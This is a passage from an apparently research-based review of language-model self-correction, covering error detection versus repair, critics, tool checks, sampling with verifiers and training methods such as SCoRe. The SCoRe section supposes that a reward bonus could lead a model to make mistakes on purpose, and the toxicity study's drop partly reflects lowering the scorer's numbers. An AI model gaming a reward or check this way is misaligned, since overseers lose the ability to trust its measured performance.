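More recent evidence also suggests that finding errors is the harder part. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, asked four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to state their confidence after each step of a maths solution. The models' average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9% at the step where Claude Opus 5.5 located the first mistake.

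Theron used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well confidence separated faulty steps from sound ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty step a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The four models scored between 0.50 and 0.56 when Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution.

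Theron then edited the stated confidence at the faulty step and let the model continue. Changing it to 10% made models reach the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than changing it to 95%. With an added instruction to rethink, the best success rate was 38.5%. So these models could often recover once given a signal of doubt, but they rarely produced one themselves. However, the same edit on a sound step cut the success rate by as much as 22.8 percentage points.

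Theron's choice of problems made repair easier. Theron tested each model only on problems it had solved in some of its eight attempts and failed in others, so every model could solve every problem in its test. In practice, many errors are on problems that the model can't solve at all.

### A precise detector that gained eight answers

Hegde included those problems and found the opposite. The experiment used Llama-2-7B, an old and weak model, which answered 367 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly. A detector checked each solution's equations and how it used the numbers in the question, and the model retried the problems that the detector flagged.

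The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong, giving a precision of 87.6%. This was just above the 85.9% needed to break even. The second attempts repaired 58 wrong answers and spoiled 50 right ones, a net gain of eight that could easily be due to chance.

A perfect detector wouldn't have helped much either. Hegde estimates that it would have gained about 66 answers with the same 540 retries, or 117 (8.9 percentage points) if it could flag all 952 wrong answers. A perfect reviser working from the existing flags would have repaired all 473 flagged errors, a gain of 36 percentage points. One more point of precision was worth about as much as one more point of repair rate, but precision could rise by only 12 points, while the repair rate could rise by 88.

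The low repair rate makes sense given the kinds of mistakes Llama-2 made. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4 to get 41, and concluded that she makes 82 dollars. The correct answer is 18. Each of the model's equations is true, so there was no arithmetic error to fix, and the detector did not flag the answer.

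About two-thirds of the wrong solutions contained no false equation. Many of the others went wrong in the first step. Hegde estimates that at most 16% of failures had any correct work before a false equation, so a retry usually meant solving the whole problem again, which the model had just failed to do. Matching the worked examples in the retry prompt to the way the first attempt had failed raised the repair rate slightly, from 15.1% to 18.5% on a separate set of failures.

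### Knowing that an answer is wrong

Stronger models also struggle to replace answers they have been told are wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested five models on four-option maths questions, telling them whether each answer was right or wrong but not which option was correct. Guessing among the other three options would fix a third of the errors. Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large fixed only 17%. GPT-4o fixed 33%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%.

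Perfect verdicts therefore helped less than one might hope, raising Mistral Large from 75.0% to 77.6% and GPT-4o from 80.1% to 86.5%. Without the verdicts, the five models already changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect some of their errors but lacked better answers to replace them with.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found similar results on harder questions. It tested five models, both in debates between copies of a model and in self-correction. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was wrong 53–94% of the time across both settings, and 65–89% of the time in self-correction alone.

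These figures don't separate finding from repairing as cleanly as the title suggests. Nilayam and colleagues count any change of answer as a detection, even if the model simply solved the problem again and got a different result. They don't count a detection if the model found a mistake but kept its answer because it had no better one. Changing one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy. They report that fewer than 2% of changes affected right answers, but the real share was probably higher, because GPT-4.1's accuracy on hard maths problems fell by a point during debates that included about 180 corrections.

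### Why detection didn't predict correction

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested three older models separately on finding errors and repairing them. Each model judged its own wrong answers to 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. In a separate test, it was asked to verify the same answers and correct any errors. In a third, it also received a hint about where the mistake was.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Errors detected | Errors corrected | Errors corrected with a hint |
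| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku detected the fewest errors but corrected the largest share of errors. The paper concludes that detection doesn't predict correction, but the experiment's design almost guarantees that result, because the correction test sent every wrong answer back for revision, whether or not the model had earlier judged it wrong.

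Detection would matter a great deal in a system that revises only flagged answers. In such a system, Claude would correct about 3% of its errors and GPT-3.5 about 22%, assuming that an error's chance of correction didn't depend on whether the model had detected it. The experiment included no correct answers, so we can't tell whether GPT-3.5 was good at spotting errors or just objected to most answers.

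The hints came from the models' own guesses about where they had gone wrong, and a wrong location can steer a model away from the real mistake. This may be why the results seem to contradict Tyen and colleagues, who found that giving models the location of an error helped. The hints also didn't hurt every model, although the paper's abstract says they did. DeepSeek-Chat went from 5 corrections out of 30 to 8 with hints, but a difference that small could be chance.

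### A critic with an AUROC of 0.94

An agent can react badly to a critic in more ways, because an interruption can disrupt everything it does afterwards. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict, from an agent's steps so far, whether the agent would fail the task. The model's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last step and let it try again, or kept the step and added a warning. The standard warning gave no hint of what was wrong.

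They tried both actions, with and without adjusting the critic's confidence scores, on three benchmarks: HotPotQA (questions that require combining facts from several sources), GAIA (general assistant tasks, such as web research) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). On ALFWorld, where the agents alone failed more than 80% of the time, the critic changed success rates by less than 3 points. The table gives the range of success rates across the four versions on the other two benchmarks.

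| Agent | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with critic | GAIA, alone | GAIA, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |

The same critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's HotPotQA score by about 26 points and made almost no difference to GLM-4.7 in the best version. The GAIA results are less certain because they cover only 30 tasks.

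An interruption can ruin a task. In one example, Qwen-3-8B was asked which star of the series *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, and it immediately had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted, so the agent started searching. The search triggered another interruption, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of tasks that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

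Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how the agents react to being interrupted, rather than predicting failure. Judging by their figures, false alarms were probably also a large part of it. The critic interrupted MiniMax-M2.1 an average of 2.7 times per task, with a limit of three, so it must have interrupted the great majority of tasks, even though the agent could solve 64% of the HotPotQA tasks on its own.

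A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because it measures how well a critic ranks cases, not how often it objects at a given threshold. This AUROC also pooled steps from whole runs on just 21 test tasks. All the harm that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from interruptions in an agent's first two steps, and an overall AUROC doesn't measure how well the critic judged those steps. In one test with Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 51% with the critic's interruptions and 49% with equally frequent interruptions at random moments.

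They also estimated a perfect critic's results by counting only interruptions on tasks the agent would otherwise have failed. For comparison, they calculated the result of running each task twice and always choosing the better run.

| Agent | Gain with perfect failure prediction (points) | Gain from the better of two runs (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
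| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 | 11.0 |

Undoing a step therefore rescued 11–18% of the failing tasks, while starting again rescued 23–31%. This is good evidence that undoing a step and trying again is a poor way to repair an agent's work. It doesn't establish a limit on what critics in general can achieve, because the estimate assumes perfect knowledge of which tasks will fail, but not of when to interrupt or what to tell the agent. A critic that explained the mistake might achieve more, although explanations written by an agent's own model had mixed effects. On HotPotQA, they raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

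### Whether the model acts on the critique

The repair rate depends on how often a model changes a wrong answer after an objection and how often the new answer is right. Tanveer recorded both in the experiment where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on olympiad problems rose from 52% to 58% when it reviewed its own solutions and to 64% when gpt-oss-20b reviewed them.

| Reviewer | First answer | Flagged | Kept | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
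| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini itself | wrong | 41 | 9 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini itself | right | 18 | 15 | – | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | wrong | 27 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | right | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |

When Gemini correctly objected to its own answer, it changed the answer 78% of the time, but only 28% of the new answers were right. gpt-oss-20b changed its answer 89% of the time, and 50% of the new answers were right. Its critiques may have been more useful, or the errors it found may have been easier to fix, but the samples are too small to tell.

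A failure to find errors does not easily explain these results. Gemini flagged 85% of its own wrong answers, far more than gpt-oss-20b did, but repaired few of them. It also made up some of its objections. For example, it rejected a correct answer of 17 circles by citing an irrelevant theorem about triangles, then changed the answer to 7.

Tanveer attributes the 15 right answers that Gemini kept after false alarms to "revision inertia", a general reluctance to change. But Gemini was much less reluctant when the objection was valid, keeping only 22% of the wrong answers it had flagged, compared with 83% of the right ones. Solving the problem again seems to have worked as a second check on the critique, perhaps because a model that got a problem right once will usually get it right again.

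A model can also ignore good critiques. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad problems. In the first, one copy planned, another solved and a third reviewed. In the second, three equal copies discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
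| Objections that were correct | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was more precise, but the solver changed its answer after only a third of the reviewer's useful critiques. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered accuracy. Putting the critique into the text the solver was working from closed part of the gap. The comparison doesn't isolate this factor, because the two systems differ in several ways and the discussion generated about 50% more text per problem.

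### The same mistake from someone else

How readily a model flags an error depends on where the error appears to come from. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs, they presented the identical statement as a message from the user, the output of a tool, or an entry in the system's memory. They tested nine models in 12 pairings of model and problem type, with 30 problems per pairing.

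In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of these changes significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the statement, and the largest increase in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the statement when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, but did so 86.7% of the time when it also appeared as a memory entry. The same change raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 16.7% to 70.0%. Repeating the statement inside Qwen's reasoning raised the rate only to 23.3%, so the extra copy alone doesn't explain the effect.

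This suggests that some models can recognise errors that they don't report. A critic's measured sensitivity may therefore depend partly on how the answer is presented, and showing a model its own answer as someone else's is an easy change to try. Relabelling wouldn't obviously fix shared blind spots, a separate problem that makes a model a poor judge of its own mistakes. The researchers also wrote the mistakes in this experiment themselves, and kept only problems where the model had failed to correct the mistake unprompted.

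More flagging did not lead to more right answers, however. Qwen's final accuracy was 76.7% when the statement appeared only in its own reasoning and 80.0% when it also appeared as a memory entry. Llama's fell from 70.0% to 56.7%. Neither change was statistically significant. The models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false statement, so flagging it could do little to improve accuracy.

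### Which limit applies when

The table compares s and R for the systems above that have both values. For the last three, R is the share of all wrong answers that the model corrected when asked to check them.

| System | Errors flagged (s) | Errors repaired (R) | Tighter limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B with Hegde's detector | 50% | 12% | repairing |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewing itself | 85% | 22% | repairing |
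| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 44% | similar |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 27% | repairing |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 57% | 17% | repairing |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 29% | finding |

In most of these rows, repairing errors limits self-correction more than finding them does, but the rows cover only a handful of mostly old or small models on maths problems. Llama-2-7B fails nearly three-quarters of grade-school problems, and the DeepSeek figures are based on 30 errors. None of these systems uses one of the strongest current models, so the table is poor evidence about whether finding or repairing errors is harder for those models.

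Whether the model could have solved the problem seems to matter most. Theron tested only problems that each model sometimes solved, and the puzzles of Tyen and colleagues consist of simple steps that PaLM 2 could often do. In those conditions, a model told that something is wrong has a fair chance of fixing it, so a better critic helps. If the model has chosen the wrong method or lacks a fact, as Llama-2 often did, it needs a better way to produce answers, and a better critic will mostly send it back to problems it can't solve. No experiment here varied solvability while keeping everything else the same, so this is an inference from comparing different studies.

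Limits on finding and repairing errors matter little for a model that is already right most of the time, because false alarms can lower its accuracy more than better finding or repairing could raise it.

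## When do outside checks or training make self-correction work?

Outside checks make self-correction work mainly by removing false alarms. If a critic never flags a right answer, revision can't lower accuracy, no matter how many errors the critic misses. Training can have a similar effect without an outside check by teaching a model to keep its right answers. But the clearest success came from training a model on its own mistakes.

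### What an outside check changes

One round of revision changes accuracy by (1 − p)sR − pfD. Different checks affect different parts of this formula.

| Check | Errors it catches (s) | False alarms (f) | Help with repair (R) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test suite | only bugs that some test triggers | almost none, if the tests are correct | shows an input on which the program fails |
| Calculator or code interpreter | wrong sums and crashes, but not a wrong method | almost none | gives the right sum or an error message |
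| Search result | false statements that the search happens to cover | some, if the page is wrong or off the subject | can supply a missing fact |
| Proof checker | every invalid step in a formal proof | none for a complete formal proof | points to the line that fails |

If f is zero, the second term disappears. For a model that starts at 95% accuracy, revising with the critic from the hundred-answer example lowers accuracy by about 2 points. Revising with a test suite that flags only half of the wrong answers, but none of the right ones, raises accuracy by 1 point at the same repair rate.

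Outside feedback that identifies the flaw in a response can also raise R. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed responses with and without such feedback. With it, a large model fixed 89% of flaws instead of 70%, and a small model fixed 53% instead of 26%.

### Search engines and interpreters

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early test of tools, had a model answer a question, check the answer with a tool and revise it, for up to three or four rounds. The tool was Google for factual questions and a Python interpreter for maths problems, which the model solved by writing a program. The paper also tested the loop without the tool, and with the tool but revising only answers that were wrong according to the answer key. The table gives accuracy for the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023.

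| Task | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool | Only wrong answers revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous factual questions) | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 69.6% |
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 80.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
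| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
| TabMWP (problems based on tables) | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% |

Search helped more than the interpreter did. A search can supply a fact the model lacks, but a program that calculates the wrong quantity can still run without an error message. Most of the large gain on TabMWP came without any tool.

Search provides some of its benefit without self-correction, an objection Kamoi and colleagues raise to comparisons of this kind. When ChatGPT could search while writing its first answer, it scored 39.1% on HotpotQA, almost as high as CRITIC. On AmbigNQ it scored only 52.0%, so whether the search came before or after the first answer seemed to matter there.

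A tool doesn't remove false alarms if a model still interprets its output. On SVAMP, self-correction lowered the older text-davinci-003's accuracy from 84.0% to 80.7%, with or without the interpreter. When an answer key was used to limit revision to wrong answers, accuracy rose to 91.0%. If the model fixed as many errors without the key, it must have changed right answers to wrong ones on about 10% of the problems.

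Gou and colleagues also used a toxicity-scoring program as the tool. Revising with its feedback cut ChatGPT's chance of producing toxic text from 19.2% to 4.0%, while revising without it raised the chance to 22.3%. But the same program also scored the results, so the drop partly reflects how well the model could lower that program's scores.

### Repairing programs

In the 2026 study *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, models criticised and revised programs for contest problems. The critics invented flaws in working programs, and the revisions then added real bugs. Accuracy didn't reliably improve and often fell. Using a smaller model as the critic, which was meant to save money, made this problem worse and led to so many extra rounds that the total cost went up. Revising only programs that failed a test would have protected the working programs that passed.

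*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed programs written by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through up to ten repair attempts. A failing program was 36 times as likely to be repaired if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. This supports the earlier inference that repair depends on whether the model could have solved the task anyway.

The first repair attempt produced just over half of the total improvement. Of the programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed unchanged through all ten attempts when the model was given only the latest critique, compared with about 49% when it was given the whole history. Providing the history didn't raise the recovery rate, and it lowered performance on the harder contest problems by 7.5 points.

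A gain over several attempts doesn't prove that a model used the feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* points out that repeated sampling or a corrected output format could produce the same gain. If revision mostly succeeds on problems that a fresh attempt would also have solved, it may be simpler to have the model write several answers and submit one that passes the check.

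### Sampling until an answer passes

Suppose a model writes N independent answers to a question, a critic accepts or rejects each, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. If the critic accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

1. An answer is right and accepted with probability p(1 − f), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − s).
2. Adding these gives the chance v that the critic accepts an answer: v = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s).
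3. The critic accepts at least one of the N answers with probability 1 − (1 − v)ᴺ.
4. An accepted answer is right with probability p(1 − f)/v.

Multiplying the last two probabilities gives

accuracy = (p(1 − f)/v) × (1 − (1 − v)ᴺ)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a version for several models. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so accuracy approaches p(1 − f)/v, the share of accepted answers that are right. More samples can't raise accuracy above that limit.

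If a model writes a correct program 30% of the time, and the tests reject 90% of wrong programs and 5% of right ones, then v, the share of programs that pass, is 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355. The ceiling is 0.285/0.355, or 80.3%.

| Programs written | At least one is right | The submitted program is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.0% | 28.5% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 66.4% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 77.9% |
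| 16 | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 80.3% |

As with filtered training data, the odds that an accepted answer is right are (p/(1 − p)) × (1 − f)/(1 − s). Missed errors matter far more here than false alarms. Catching 99% of wrong programs instead of 90% would raise the ceiling to 97.6%, while removing every false alarm would raise it only to 81.1%. False alarms are usually the greater danger when an accurate model revises its answers, so a developer might want a stricter critic for choosing among many answers than for deciding whether to revise one.

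When there is only one program to test, the tests in this example lower accuracy because they sometimes reject it when it is right. Iyengar found a larger drop with a coding agent on real software bugs. The agent fixed 32.5% of them on one attempt, but only 25.1% when a critic model had to approve the fix first.

The formula also assumes that every question is equally hard. Llama-3-8B got competition maths problems right 27% of the time on average. If its chance had been 27% on every problem, ten tries would have included a right answer 96% of the time. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

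### Passing the tests and being right

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of simple programming tasks. They took programs that passed each task's original tests and checked them against a much larger set of hidden tests. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Some models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote.

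Iyengar analysed similar data and found seemingly the opposite. On one of the benchmarks, only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o.

Both can be true because Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests miss 5% of its errors, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and the tests miss 30% of its errors. In both cases, 4.5% of all programs are wrong and pass. But 69% of the weak model's passing programs are right, compared with 95% of the strong model's. So a test suite's sensitivity can fall as the model improves, even while the programs that pass become more likely to be right.

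Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if submitting a wrong program carries a penalty. The best number was often below ten, even when generating more attempts carried no penalty. Extra attempts can turn from helpful to harmful only because tasks differ in difficulty. When a model has failed a task several times, the task is probably hard, and a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

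Adding critics doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language models on answers to 500 maths problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Acceptance of wrong answers grew by a larger factor, so the ceiling calculated from these averages fell slightly. On difficult science questions, where fewer wrong answers were accepted by most of the critics, using nine verdicts raised final accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

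The best way to divide computation between writing answers and checking them therefore varies with the task. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates the rates from a small set of questions with known answers, then uses the formula to choose how many answers to sample, from which models, and how much to check them. Across seven benchmarks, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one benchmark. For the coding agent, SPLIT used no critic with one attempt, a lenient critic with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

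### Choosing an answer or revising one

A critic that is too weak for revising can still be good enough for choosing. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, proved that accuracy after this kind of sampling depends on Youden's index J. If the system keeps sampling until the critic accepts an answer, their result rearranges to

gain in accuracy = p(1 − p)J/v

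which is positive for any critic better than chance. In the programming example, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.85/0.355, or 50 points, which takes the model from 30% to its 80% ceiling.

Revising flagged answers requires a more accurate critic than discarding them and trying again. With the critic from the hundred-answer example, the model that starts at 95% accuracy falls to 92.9% if it revises flagged answers. If it instead discards them and answers afresh until the critic accepts, its accuracy rises to 98.6%. When the critic wrongly rejects a correct answer, a fresh attempt is right 95% of the time, while a revision that tries to fix the supposed error is right only 25% of the time.

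That comparison favours sampling because it treats all questions as equally hard. If the model fails the same questions every time, sampling doesn't help, but a useful critique might. Gou and colleagues compared the two methods on factual questions, using the answer key to guide both. Revising wrong answers beat picking the best of several new ones by 4.5 points for text-davinci-003 and 3.3 for ChatGPT. But only the revisions drew on search results, which may explain the difference.

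### When models can't use good feedback

Even very good feedback leaves some errors unrepaired. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, if there was one, the full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback. The models revised only wrong answers, so only unrepaired errors could keep their final accuracy below 100%.

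Accuracy mostly levelled off after two to four rounds. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the valid feedback. Even the best models stayed 15–25% below that level on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA.

Models did much better with detailed feedback than when told only that their answer was wrong. With detailed feedback, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, up from about 47%, and 96.5% on GPQA, up from about 86%. The 86% is surprising because a model that ruled out one option after each failure would answer every four-option question correctly by its fourth attempt. On other multiple-choice tests, the models often kept returning to one or two options that they had already been told were wrong.

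Jiang and colleagues forced some variety by having the model write 25 answers each time and discarding any that had already failed. This helped, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained the shortfall.

Depending on the task, 63–100% of the remaining errors by two versions of Claude 3.7 were attributed to "feedback resistance". The term covers any case in which the feedback was clear and the model still failed, so some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than resistance to feedback. No model exceeded 20% accuracy when multiplying five-digit numbers under unfamiliar arithmetic rules, even after ten rounds of feedback.

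### Training a model to correct itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers to competition maths problems without outside feedback. Before this training, telling the model that there might be an error in its answer lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

They first tried training the model to imitate successful corrections. STaR kept the model's own revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one, while Pair-SFT matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The table compares these methods with SCoRe, the reinforcement-learning method they developed. The paper reports changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong as shares of all problems, so c and γ are calculated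 from those figures.

| Training | First answer | Revised answer | Wrong answers fixed (c) | Right answers spoiled (γ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
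| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the models learned to make few changes or none, which is an easy way to avoid spoiling right answers. Second, the mistakes in the training data came from an earlier version of the model. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own answers deals with the second problem, but not the first. A model can earn as much reward by getting the first answer right and leaving it alone as by learning to correct mistakes. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages:

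1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore has to improve the second answer separately from the first.
2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The bonus is α for changing a wrong answer to a right one, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and zero if nothing changes. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. If we add up the rewards, a wrong answer followed by a right one then earns more (1 + α) than two right answers (2), so a model could learn to make mistakes on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. The gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.6 without the bonus, and to 2.2 without the first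 stage.

SCoRe turned an 11.2-point loss from revision into a 4.4-point gain. Most of this 15.6-point improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 1.4% of all problems, down from 15.8%. Revision fixed wrong answers on 5.8% of problems, up from 4.6%. Training that targeted only the first answer reached 61.8% accuracy without any revision, so learning to revise added 2.6 points over simpler training.

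After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 52.4% of the HumanEval programming tasks on its first attempt and 64.6% after revision. It corrected 32% of its wrong programs, compared with 17% before training, and broke 6% of its correct ones, compared with 9%. These rates are fairly rough because HumanEval has only 164 tasks.

SCoRe used answer keys and tests during training but not afterwards. Replacing them with an unreliable critic would introduce the problems of noisy rewards. Kumar and colleagues also trained for only one round of revision, so their results don't show whether later rounds would help.

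### Why invented mistakes didn't teach correction

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if models could learn from invented mistakes instead. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. A fifth of the worked solutions used for training contained inserted wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the right step. The models were trained to predict the admission and the correction, but not the mistake.

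The models became good at noticing invented mistakes but often missed natural ones, which came from versions of the same models trained only on clean solutions.

| Model and task | Invented mistakes noticed | Natural mistakes noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In the last of these cases, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the invented mistakes but only 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural mistake, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

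The invented mistakes included realistic ones. For multiplication, a sample of 10,000 invented versions of a step contained the model's exact mistake at least 95% of the time. The difference is probably in when the mistakes occur. An invented mistake can appear at a step the model would have got right, so it conflicts with what the model would predict, whereas a natural mistake is the model's own prediction. The experiment didn't count false alarms, and it used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which may learn differently from large ones.

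### Systems that check their own proofs

Mathematical proofs are harder to critique because they often have no final answer to compare with an answer key. Several systems still solve olympiad problems by writing a proof, then repeatedly checking and revising it.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such critics are. They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model judge each of 204 competition proofs five times and took the majority verdict.

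| Instructions to the critic | Right proofs rejected (f) | Accepted proofs that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose | 0.1% | 18% |
| From a proof-grading benchmark | under 0.1% | 23% |
| From an olympiad-solving agent | 13% | 58% |
| From the benchmark, after training the critic | 5% | 54% |

With the general instructions, the critic accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Unless it did worse than chance, at most about 18% of all the proofs were correct, so the critic with the olympiad agent's instructions must have caught at least 86% of the wrong ones. Two in five of the proofs it accepted were still wrong, because so many of the proofs were wrong to begin with.

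The critic may have learned more about style than mathematics. Training made it much better at judging proofs, but no better at recognising solutions with a wrong final answer. On another proof benchmark, a rule based only on the word "triangle" and a row of dashes was right 65% of the time.

Olympiad systems compensate for errors in individual checks by checking each proof many times. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) uses the same model to write, criticise and revise proofs. The critic lists critical errors and gaps, an optional review deletes objections that seem mistaken, and the model revises the proof. The system accepts a proof only after five checks in a row find no serious problem. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5.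 On a university competition, it scored 94.5% with Gemini, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

Requiring five clean checks raises both s and f. If each check independently caught 80% of wrong proofs and rejected 10% of right ones, only 0.03% of wrong proofs would pass all five, but so would only 59% of right ones. Those false alarms are tolerable if revision does little damage. When the model disagrees with an objection, it is instructed to make the proof clearer, which needn't make a right proof wrong. Huang and Yang did not measure their critic's accuracy, but their impression was that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes objected to steps that any mathematician would accept.

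In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the critic instead of relying on instructions. Mathematicians scored sample proofs, and the critic was rewarded for matching their scores. But it could match a low score while reporting flaws that didn't exist, so they trained a second critic to check whether the reported flaws were real. Adding this check to the training raised the average quality of the first critic's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately it scored proofs. The second critic produced those quality ratings, so they aren't independent evidence.

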